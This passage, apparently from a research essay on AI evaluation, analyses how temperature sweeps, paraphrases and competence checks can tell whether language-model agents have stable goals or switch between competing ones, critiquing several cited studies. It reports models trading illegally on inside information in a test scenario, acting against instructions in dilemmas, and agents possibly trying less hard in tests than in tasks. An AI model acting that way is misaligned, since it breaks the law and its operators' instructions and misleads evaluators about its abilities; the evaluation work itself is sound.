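If a transcript contains an argument for the cheap supplier followed by an order from the other one, it looks like a mistake, and the model may try to correct it. Cutting the reasons from both copies would show how much this affects the results. Hidden reasoning can't be edited, so the test works best on open-weight models. Even when the agent's choice follows the plan, the agent may not be pursuing a goal. If the plan contains a wrong emissions figure, for example, the agent may just be repeating an error. Only different questions, for which the old answer and the old figure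 are no use, can show whether the agent has something like a lasting concern for emissions.

### Varying on purpose

Besides error and changes of state, choices sometimes vary because people want to vary them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had participants choose between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. When the same question came up three times, far apart and without warning, 90% of participants gave different answers on at least some questions. When it came up three times in a row and participants knew it would, 71% still did.

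Neither forgetting nor a slow change of mood can explain why participants varied their answers when the same question was repeated in a row. The variation occurred almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Some participants (29%) paid a small fee at least once to have a coin flip decide. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers in a row said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge.

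In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva consider, a person has several utility functions and judges each option by whichever function is least favorable to it. If lottery A looks good under one function and bad under another, and lottery B is the other way round, a mixture of the two isn't too bad under either. The person then strictly prefers tossing a coin between them to choosing either one outright. Although the person has several standards of value, the same rule produces every choice, rather than different standards controlling the choice at different times.

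This reading of the experiment is open to dispute. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out preferences that change from one question to the next. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney reports a later experiment designed to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to ordinary stochastic choice and only a small part to a taste for mixing or to incomplete preferences.

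A language model can't spread its choices across fresh runs, but it can within an episode, and deliberate hedging of this kind would produce too many reversals. If the model chooses one option 59% of the time overall, independent draws give an average of 48 reversals per 100 pairs of answers, and the true-and-error model can never predict more than that. A count of 70 would need another explanation. The model could be hedging, or it may take the repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

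The company could copy the coin-flip fee by offering its purchasing agent a third option, a random draw between the two suppliers that costs an extra €50. An agent with one preference ordering and occasional errors should rarely choose the draw, and a price subagent or an emissions subagent in sole control would pick the supplier it prefers. Subagents that bargain might well agree to the draw, so an agent that keeps paying for it could be settling an internal dispute, though it could also be hedging.

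## Temperature sweeps and what they can separate

Temperature is the easiest source of variation to control because an evaluator can change it with a single number. In a temperature sweep, the evaluator repeats a task at several temperatures and records how the choices shift. For one-token answers, the shift follows arithmetically from the model's token probabilities, while for longer runs it depends on where in the run the decisive random draw happens. Lowering the temperature therefore won't necessarily remove sampling noise and leave goal-switching in place.

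### One-token answers

Drawing a token with softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* and use it to measure preferences. The noise on score $z_i$ is $T g_i$, where $T$ is the temperature and each $g_i$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, which gives a value below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

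Suppose token $i$ draws $g_i = x$. It beats token $j$ if $g_j$ is below $x + (z_i - z_j)/T$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-x}e^{(z_j-z_i)/T})$. The probability of beating every rival is the product of these terms. Multiplying that product by the Gumbel density, $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and integrating over $x$ gives

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-Ke^{-x}\right)dx=\frac{1}{K},\qquad K=\sum_j e^{(z_j-z_i)/T}$$

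and $1/K$ is the softmax formula. One-token answers to a single prompt therefore always fit Luce's model, whether or not the network contains anything like a utility function.

With two options, the temperature simply divides the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p(A,B)}{1-p(A,B)}=\frac{z_A-z_B}{T}$$

If the purchasing agent splits 60/40 at temperature 1, it must split 55/45 at temperature 2, 69/31 at 0.5 and 98/2 at 0.1. This holds whether the gap between the scores comes from a near-tie, a unit conversion error or a compromise between subagents inside the network. Subagents also can't take turns at random here, because the network computes its scores without any random draw, apart from rounding effects. Since the split at one temperature determines the split at all the others, the sweep adds no evidence about subagents.

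A one-token sweep is still a good check on the sampling setup. If the split stays at 60/40 when the evaluator asks for a temperature of 0.1, the provider is probably ignoring the setting. Smaller departures from the formula can have other causes. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which breaks the formula. A label may also correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space, and their combined probability doesn't scale exactly as 1/T. The model may also put some probability on tokens that mean neither A nor B. In Buchanan and Foster's data, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens.

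### Patterns across several pairs

Each pair of options is a separate prompt, so the score gaps for A–B and B–C may not add up to the gap for A–C. If they do add up, they do so at every temperature, and sampling adds noise to the estimated choice probabilities but can't make the true ones inconsistent. With 20 sampled answers per pair and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

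If the log-odds gaps are inconsistent with each other, the temperature can affect which tests detect the inconsistency. But weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity depend only on how choice probabilities compare with each other and with 0.5. Dividing log-odds by T changes neither comparison, so a set of one-token choices passes each of these tests either at every temperature above zero or at none.

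Changing the temperature can change whether the triangle inequality holds, though, because the inequality adds probabilities. At temperature 1, probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for A–B, B–C and A–C give a triangle sum of 0.8 and pass. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.69, 0.69 and 0.31, the sum rises to 1.08, and they fail. Raising the temperature can also turn a failure into a pass. Bob's advisor, with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, fails with a sum of 1.1, but a language model with those probabilities at temperature 1 would have 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60 at temperature 2 and would pass with a sum of 0.90.

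Temperature affects how to read the moral rankings of Wasson and colleagues, who took their probabilities at temperature 1. Their finding that 36 of 60 sets of choices fit a single ordering at the 50% threshold would hold at any temperature, but their finding that only 13 sets fit a mixture of orderings might not. At lower temperatures, the same network would also meet their stricter 90% threshold more easily, since a 75% choice at temperature 1 becomes a 90% choice at 0.5. Anyone could redo these counts from the published probabilities without querying a model again.

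Buchanan and Foster's tests show how consistent models can be across prompts. They had 12 models choose, without reasoning first, between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. All runs in the main experiment used temperature 1. Averaged over both positions, every model's choices always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative, and at least 86% of the scorable triples were transitive.

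The models did much worse when the options did not differ in substance. When the same portfolio appeared under two labels, most models put nearly all the probability on one of them. In the seven open-weight models, position alone decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal value. An evaluator who looks for goal-switching only near a tie is therefore looking where position bias is strongest.

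Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this change as $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log-odds and a score of 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12. But $D$ shrinks as the temperature rises, and Gemma responds to differences between portfolios about 40 times as strongly as Llama does. If all of Gemma's comparisons shifted by the same amount, its score would rise from 0.12 to about 0.86 at temperature 10. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect Gemma's greater decisiveness rather than lower consistency.

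### Answers that come after reasoning

When a model writes a plan or a chain of reasoning before it answers, temperature affects every token, and an early token may largely determine the final one. In the purchasing agent's runs that open with "compare prices first", the cheap supplier has a 99% probability at the final token, compared with 1% in runs that open with emissions. Neither figure shows the 60/40 split, so the evaluator needs the share of choices over many complete runs, or the average of the final-token probabilities over those runs.

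Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they could not extract a comparable probability after a model had reasoned. They acknowledge evidence that models reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate before answering, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive.

Whole-run frequencies may not follow the 1/T rule. The table shows how often the purchasing agent picks the cheap supplier under five invented mechanisms, all of which produce a 60% share at temperature 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each step has only the alternatives mentioned.

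| What the random draws decide | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer, which is a near-tie | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| The opening plan, which the agent follows 99% of the time at T = 1 | 54% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| The opening plan, with two equally likely wordings for "price first" and one for "emissions first" | 63% | 60% | 53% | 10% |
| One hard step in a unit conversion, right 40% of the time | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
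| Twenty easy steps in a unit conversion, all right 40% of the time | 98% | 60% | 4% | 0% |

Even a perfect temperature sweep can fail to separate sampling noise, turn-taking and a capability limit. The near-tie, the simple plan and the single hard step could be examples of these, in that order, and they are practically indistinguishable.

The long conversion stands out because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its success rate from 40% to 96%. Each of its twenty steps succeeds 95.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.8% at 0.5. At the lower temperature, the agent that cares about emissions nearly always finds the low-emission supplier. A choice that reverses like this as the temperature falls suggests that small errors are accumulating, although the plan with two wordings also reverses.

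Suppose an agent can open a "price first" plan with either of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and an "emissions first" plan with one token that has a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, the price plan appears in 60% of runs. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent picks the most likely token, which opens the emissions plan. If these plans belonged to two subagents, the one with the smaller share of runs at temperature 1 would end up always in control.

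### Published sweeps

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) includes the most detailed recent sweep on an agent task, in an appendix. The sweep uses an existing scenario in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. Seven models went through it at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs each time.

| Model | Share of runs with illegal trading |
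|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59–76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, peak of 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |

DeepSeek's curve doesn't look like a near-tie on one token. Under the 1/T rule, a rate that starts near zero climbs towards 50% without ever falling. The rise could come from many individually unlikely openings that lead to the trade, or from small slips in applying a rule against it. It could also come from two subagents, one of which gets control only when sampling departs from the most likely text. Reading the runs to see where the trading and non-trading ones diverge would help separate these explanations more than adding temperatures.

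At temperature zero, 300 runs of Mistral from the same prompt should all end the same way, yet at most 76% of them broke the law. Libert and colleagues also repeated their batches of 300 six times, and the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, with no less variation at low temperatures. At rates near 50%, chance differences between independent runs would be enough to spread six such batches over about seven points. At temperature zero, the variation must come from something other than token sampling.

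Studies of preferences and traits have mostly found that temperature has small effects. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", with up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. Rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 correlated at 0.976 or more with those at temperature 1. A 2025 EMNLP paper that profiles models in the role of a teacher likewise reports that temperature had limited influence on personality and moral-development scores, with moderate changes only in a few social traits such as extroversion and humor.

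Like the accuracy scores in Mazeika and colleagues' study, these results are compatible with frequent switching, because a ranking can stay the same while individual choices become much more or less predictable.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is more useful here because it reports each case separately. It shows how often each model chose each of two patients in 14 cases at temperatures 0, 1 and 2. The majority choice changes in the same two cases for every model, one involving an extra daily drink and the other an extra dependent. Independent sampling noise would be unlikely to change the majority in the same cases for every model, so the patients' attributes are the more likely cause.

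### Combining temperature with paraphrases

A temperature sweep is more informative when the evaluator also rewords the task without changing its content. The table shows what the evaluator can conclude from the results at temperature 0 if the agent switched between options at temperature 1.

| | Paraphrases give the same result | Paraphrases give different results |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated runs agree** | Token sampling triggered the earlier switching. A near-tie, slips in a calculation and turn-taking are all still possible. | Token sampling doesn't explain the differences. The agent may be sensitive to wording or misread some versions, or the wording may determine which subagent gets control. |
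| **Repeated runs disagree** | Something else varies, such as rounding or the environment, or the provider ignores the temperature setting. | Wording matters and something else varies too. The evaluator has to compare shares over many runs. |

If goal-switching disappears at temperature zero, the agent may still be a coalition of subagents. Turn-taking needs random sampling to pass control from one subagent to another, and temperature zero removes that randomness. One subagent then wins every time, usually the one that won most often at higher temperatures, so the runs would look like those of a unified agent.

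Differences between paraphrases can be very large. In the insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues changed surface details such as company names, tool names and sentence structure. They ran each version 300 times, as before, at temperature 0.7. The rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, and it varied by 49 to 71 points for the other three models that traded at all. Changing the temperature had moved the rate by 48 points at most. With 300 runs, the standard error of each rate is under three points, so sampling noise can't explain these ranges, even at a nonzero temperature.

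Their main experiment found the same sensitivity in newer models. Nine models were given three new dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions to wait for legal review, with 100 runs for each combination of paraphrase and stakes. With the stakes held constant, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied by up to 99 points across five paraphrases of a dilemma. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

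Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may have a stable underlying policy that surface features distort, partly because of competing objectives, or may have no policy beneath their responses to wording. A coalition of subagents could fit the first reading, but so could a unified agent that misreads some versions. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, replacing full sentences with a compact table cut Llama 3.1 8B's estimated aversion to risk by a factor of about 60, but that is not a good reason to infer that tables activate a reckless subagent.

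Trhlik and colleagues placed the same comparisons inside different writing tasks, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. Across five models, 77% of country-trait combinations shifted significantly in rank between at least two tasks. Sampling noise is again a poor explanation. But a unified agent might reasonably choose differently for a different audience, so these shifts are weaker evidence of conflicting goals than the same shifts under a pure paraphrase would be.

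### When the temperature is locked

Many reasoning models don't allow a temperature sweep. When GPT-5 launched in 2025, OpenAI's API accepted only the default temperature for it, as with the earlier o-series reasoning models. Anthropic's API didn't allow temperature changes while Claude's extended thinking was on. These rules vary between models, so evaluators have to check the documentation for the exact version. Some APIs ignore an unsupported setting without returning an error. Libert and colleagues do not say whether their settings took effect for GPT-5, so the eleven measurements behind its flat line at zero may all have been taken at the same temperature.

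The obvious substitute for temperature is the amount of reasoning, which many providers let users adjust, but it changes more than the noise. When Buchanan and Foster let four small open-weight models reason before choosing, their choices became more deterministic, as they would at a lower temperature. The scale of the scores rose by between 4% and a factor of almost five. But estimated risk aversion also changed, falling by almost half in Llama 3.1 8B and rising in two of the others. Position bias grew in all four models and changed direction in one. If a model chooses differently with more reasoning, the cause could therefore be less noise, a different valuation or stronger position bias.

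If the temperature is locked, it is probably better to leave the reasoning setting unchanged and run every combination of wording and option order several times at the default temperature.

With open-weight reasoning models, the evaluator can use different temperatures for different parts of a run. One version samples the opening plan at temperature 1 and the rest at zero, and the other does the reverse. If the simple opening plan decides the purchasing agent's choice, the agent picks the cheap supplier in 60% of runs in the first version and 99% in the second. If a near-tie at the final token decides it, the rates are 100% and 60%. If the twenty-step conversion decides it, the rates are 0% and 60%. Comparing the two versions shows which part of the run contains the random draw that affects the choice, which an ordinary sweep can't show. A single hard step would still look like a near-tie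 if it came late, or like a choice of plan if it came in the opening, so the evaluator also has to test whether the agent can do the conversion.

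## Competence checks on the same tasks

An agent that lacks the skill for one goal often serves another instead. The purchasing agent values emissions highly but buys on price in the 60% of runs where it fails to convert the units. Someone who saw only the orders might conclude that the agent usually cares about price and sometimes about emissions. The same can happen with any two objectives if one is harder than the other. A coding agent that has to make a program both faster and easier to read may only tidy the code because it can't find a faster algorithm.

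To find out whether this has happened, the evaluator has to test the skill itself, on the same tasks.

### One goal at a time

The basic control keeps the orders the same and changes the instruction. In separate sets of runs, the company tells the agent to consider only price, only emissions, or both. It should let the agent answer that it can't tell. Otherwise the agent may guess, and a guess between two suppliers is right half the time, so an agent that can work out the answer in 40% of cases would score 70%. In a fourth set of runs, the company asks for both goals again but states all emissions in tonnes, so the agent doesn't need to convert units.

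The table shows how often the agent would pick the low-emission supplier under four explanations, all of which give 40% in the original task. In the first three rows, the agent can do the conversion.

| | Price only | Emissions only | Both | Both, emissions in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie in a single ordering | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Subagents take turns but obey a single-goal instruction | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
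| Subagents take turns whatever the instruction | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Single ordering, conversion works in 40% of runs | 0% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

If the low-emission share jumps once the figures are in tonnes, the conversion was the obstacle. If it stays at 40%, the conversion doesn't explain the split. A near-tie and turn-taking would then both remain possible, because the first two rows are identical throughout.

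The emissions-only runs are not enough on their own. In the third row, subagents that ignore the instruction produce the same 40% on those runs as an agent that can't convert units. The price-only runs separate the two cases, because an agent that can't convert units can still find the lower price.

In practice, lack of skill may explain only part of the split. Let s be the share of emissions-only runs in which the agent finds the low-emission supplier, and m the share of low-emission choices when it has both goals. If skill were the only obstacle, m would equal s. More generally,

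$$w=\frac{m}{s}$$

estimates how often the agent picks the low-emission supplier when it is able to identify it. With s = 0.8 and m = 0.4, w is 0.5, so something besides skill is responsible for many of the cheap orders. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of w is about 0.07.

With s = m = 0.4, w is 1, but its standard error is 0.17, so an agent that turned away from emissions in a quarter of its runs could easily produce that result. Competence checks are therefore least informative on tasks that the agent can barely do, so an evaluator looking for goal-switching should choose tasks on which s is close to 1.

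The formula also assumes that the conversion works equally often in both conditions, but converting may be harder when the agent is handling two goals at once. To check this, the company could have the agent write down each supplier's emissions in tonnes before ordering, and look only at the runs with correct figures. If the conversion was the only obstacle, the agent will pick the low-emission supplier in all of those runs. Asking for the figures might draw the agent's attention to emissions, so the company should compare the overall split with and without the request.

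Another option is to move the difficulty to the other goal. The quotes could give emissions in tonnes but prices in several currencies with volume discounts. An agent limited by skill should now lean towards the low-emission supplier, while one that can do both calculations should choose as before. Chawla and colleagues found several orderings for city populations, and a similar check would be to give the models the populations and see whether the extra orderings disappear.

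### How much of its skill an agent uses

Many tasks have better and worse results instead of a right answer. For these, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual return}-\text{random return}}{\text{return at full use of measured skill}-\text{random return}}$$

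The return is the total reward in the task, averaged over runs. A score of 1 means the agent uses all its relevant skill, and 0 means it does only as well as random actions. A negative score means it does worse than random, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated its skill.

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can using two of four blocks with heights of 6, 7, 8 and 10 cm. Random pairs average 15.5 cm and the best pair reaches 18 cm. The agent can't measure perfectly, but would average 17.5 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15.5)/(17.5 − 15.5) = 0.5. Another agent might measure so poorly that 16.5 cm is the best average it could achieve. If its towers also average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.

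The return at full use of skill is hypothetical, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by simulation. Their blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model determines the height of a single block, and they record its errors. Each of the 10,000 simulation runs adds errors drawn from those records to the real heights from the tower task, picks the two blocks that then appear tallest, and records their true combined height.

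Repeated measurement greatly reduces errors. An agent comparing blocks of 8.0 and 8.5 cm would pick the wrong one 33% of the time with one reading of each, but only 9% of the time if it averaged ten readings of each.

A second task gives the model the heights of the blocks and asks it only to state how to divide them all into two towers of roughly equal height. The subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it can evaluate them, and whether it selects the best. In the third task, the model also has to build the towers, while a random action replaces its chosen one 20% of the time and irrelevant Wikipedia text appears 20% of the time. The fourth task adds measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds each time.

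Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their margins of error include a full score. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a suboptimal pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

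These results show that a model can perform poorly without lacking skill, but they don't show that another goal was responsible. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A unified agent could also trade careful measuring for brevity and speed.

An average score also doesn't show how the shortfall is spread over runs. An agent that uses all its skill in half of its runs and acts at random in the rest has an average score of 0.5, as does an agent that makes the same mediocre effort in every run. Counting the measurements in each run would help distinguish them, because the first agent's counts should form two clusters.

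The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general property of each model. Encouragement had only a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the tallest-tower task, but they were still well below what its measured skill allowed.

Everitt and colleagues have to assume that the models understand how the subtasks fit together. Judging from their logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood this, although some needed prompting to consider more than their first arrangement. Long contexts could also have made the models worse at measuring. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single context. The models usually did better than on the full task, so context length can't fully explain their weaker performance there. A smaller concern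 is that the analysis leaves out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Some of these may have been cases of low goal-directedness.

The score also applies only to the goal the evaluator chose. Suppose the company scores its purchasing agent on emissions alone, with a return of 1 for the low-emission supplier and 0 for the cheap one. Random choice gives 0.5. Full use of the agent's skill gives 0.7, because it knows the answer in 40% of runs and guesses right in half of the rest. But an agent with both goals picks the cheap supplier when it doesn't know the emissions figures, so its return is 0.4 and its score is (0.4 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = −0.5. It appears to work against low emissions, although it puts them ahead of price whenever it knows the figures.

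Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which at the time often invented the environment's replies. Developers have since released far more capable models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the code is public, so anyone could repeat the tests.

### A key that opens nothing

More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's moves with the shortest route to a goal. They control for difficulty in other ways than by calculating the ratio above. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. It saw a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The agent ran ten times on each grid, at temperature 0.7, and made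 fewer optimal moves on grids that were larger or had more walls.

Arghal and colleagues then altered each grid without changing its difficulty by mirroring it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapping the start and the goal. These changes keep the walls equivalent and the shortest route the same length, so task difficulty would be unlikely to explain a large change in behaviour. They found no significant difference in any of their metrics. However, this kind of test detects a shift in one direction across all the grids, so it could miss an agent that did better on half of the transformed grids and worse on the other half.

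In one set of grids in the next experiments, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Because the agent almost always succeeded in both versions, a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the detours.

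Whether 75% is high depends on the chance rate, which Arghal and colleagues don't report. On an open grid, about half of all moves bring the agent closer to a randomly placed key, but the share among non-optimal moves depends on where the key is. If the goal is up and to the right, the non-optimal moves are down and left. None of these moves go towards the key if it is also up and to the right, and all of them do if it is down and to the left. If the key is in either of the other two directions, half of them do. The average is 50% if all four directions are equally common, but it would be higher in a set of grids where the key is mostly in the opposite direction from the goal. In a maze, the only non-optimal move available may be one that leads to the key.

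There were also few non-optimal moves, since 97.2% of moves were optimal. If runs averaged 10 to 15 moves, 100 runs would contain about 30 to 40 non-optimal ones. These would tend to cluster, because a detour to a key three squares away takes three non-optimal moves in a row. A handful of detours could account for most of the 75%.

The 17% needs a baseline too, because an agent that ignored the key would sometimes walk over it. Arghal and colleagues could get one by removing the key from the same grids and counting how often the agent crosses the square where it had been.

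Arghal and colleagues did use a matched control in another test, where two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key. In about 100 runs, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, which would rarely happen by chance if it had no preference between the routes. But it might have preferred that route even without the key. The control grids, which had the same layout but no key, could settle this, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent took the same route in them.

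They report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, and they treat the low figure as an effect of the key. But two runs at temperature 0.7 can differ without any key. An agent that took one of two routes 67% of the time, with or without the key, would take the same route in two independent runs 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. Pairs of runs on the same route would overlap almost completely and the other pairs slightly, so the average could be around 60%. The key also seemed to lower the success rate, from 75.5% to 71.4%, but the standard error of that difference is about six points if the runs are independent.

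Putting the key on the other route in half of the runs would be a simple improvement to the test. If the agent is attracted to the key, it should pick up the key about 67% of the time on either route. If it just prefers one route, the rate should fall to about 33% when the key moves.

Even a real attraction to the key would not necessarily be a second goal. The prompt used in all the key experiments explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent needs a key to open a door. An agent with one goal might therefore collect the key as a precaution, especially on the two-route grids, where doing so adds no steps. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

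Such an association could produce the detours out of habit, without the agent valuing any outcome. Calling it a goal would be more justified if the agent still went for the key after being told in the prompt that the key was useless, planned routes around walls to reach it, and took short detours more readily than long ones.

### Reasonable moves on a mistaken map

A non-optimal move may also be the best one given an agent's mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to identify what was in each square of the grid. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of squares right. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached 39%. The nonlinear probe usually found the agent and the goal, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares and often missed walls.

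Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so they attribute many failures to an inaccurate internal map rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a good idea for a competence check, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map, and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. If the agent acted on the decoded map, one would expect the opposite, so some of the map's errors probably come from the probe. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

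They also tested whether the agent's move would change if they copied in internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying it at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying it at all layers always did. A probe can therefore read a position from a layer that doesn't control the move by itself.

Finding the goal square on a decoded map also does not show that the agent wants to get there, because the network could represent the key's position just as clearly without having any goal that involves the key. Decoded plans would be more relevant, but they were short. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, but no probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly more than about 7% of the time. Random guessing would be expected to get all five right 0.1% of the time, so 7% is still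 far above chance.

### Why bias and variance can't reveal subagents

The split of error into bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI* gave the same figures for all three explanations of the purchasing agent's choices. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

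where i runs over the questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Most estimates use at least 30 samples per question. For the knowledge questions, these came from ten sets of worked examples with three samples each, so the variance combines sampling noise with sensitivity to the examples.

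One version of the split uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the answer and the truth. Suppose one agent serves the wrong goal in half of its runs and another tosses a fair coin. Code the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). Both agents have an average answer of (0.5, 0.5), so

$$\text{bias}^2=(1-0.5)^2+(0-0.5)^2=0.5$$

Each single answer is also a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5. The two agents have identical scores.

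If an agent choosing between two answers is wrong with probability q, its squared bias is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence is then 1 − q, which equals its accuracy. With more questions or more possible answers, the measure also shows whether errors concentrate on the same questions and the same wrong answers, but it still doesn't show whether the errors within one run are related.

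The software tasks could provide that information, because each run records which tests the repaired program passes. Suppose one agent's repair passes only test A in half of its runs and only test B in the rest, while another agent's repair passes each test independently with 50% probability. Both agents have the same bias and variance, because the bias-variance split treats each test separately. But the first agent never passes both tests, while the second passes both in a quarter of its runs. The data are public, so someone could look for such patterns, which might reflect two misunderstandings of the bug rather than two goals.

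High bias doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal either. If the purchasing agent misread the units the same way every time, its error would be pure bias even though it was trying to reduce emissions.

The paper's main finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason longer or take more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty is a confound, as it was in Mehta's 8,000 runs. The paper therefore also compares runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than the median had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

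*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison, which would make it a property of the questions rather than the models: a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The experiment doesn't rule this out. Under either explanation, longer reasoning can lead runs to different answers without a change of goal, so which one is right matters little for the question of subagents.

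The results on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose slightly, and those results were noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function, and making them larger reduced bias faster than variance. The paper concludes that advanced AI systems doing complex tasks are likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

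RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. He also distinguishes bias from a lack of ability from bias from a propensity to pursue the wrong thing, and argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment were bad at the task rather than misaligned. He adds that because the measure is a ratio, a model that almost never fails can still be highly "incoherent". The formula for two answers supports this last point, since error-incoherence rises from 60% to 99% when the error rate falls from 40% to 1%.

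A reply to RobertM from the paper's side accepts that some of the writing overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" caused confusion. It suggests the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The reply also says that the study did not examine whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. A test for subagents needs to measure that correlation and check competence, because one misread figure can also produce related errors throughout a run.

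*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that the total hides failures with different causes and remedies. This seems right, but the criticisms don't make the measure useless. It can show that a model's errors are too inconsistent to come from a single fixed wrong goal, but not whether they come from several goals or none.

### When the agent doesn't try equally hard

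Most of these checks assume that an agent tries as hard in the test as in the task. If it doesn't, the evaluator can blame the wrong cause. Suppose the purchasing agent can convert the units 80% of the time when it tries, but tries in only half of the test runs. The measured skill is then s = 0.4. If the agent also picks the low-emission supplier in 40% of the runs with both goals, w is 1, and lack of skill seems to explain all of its failures. With the true skill of 0.8, w would be 0.5.

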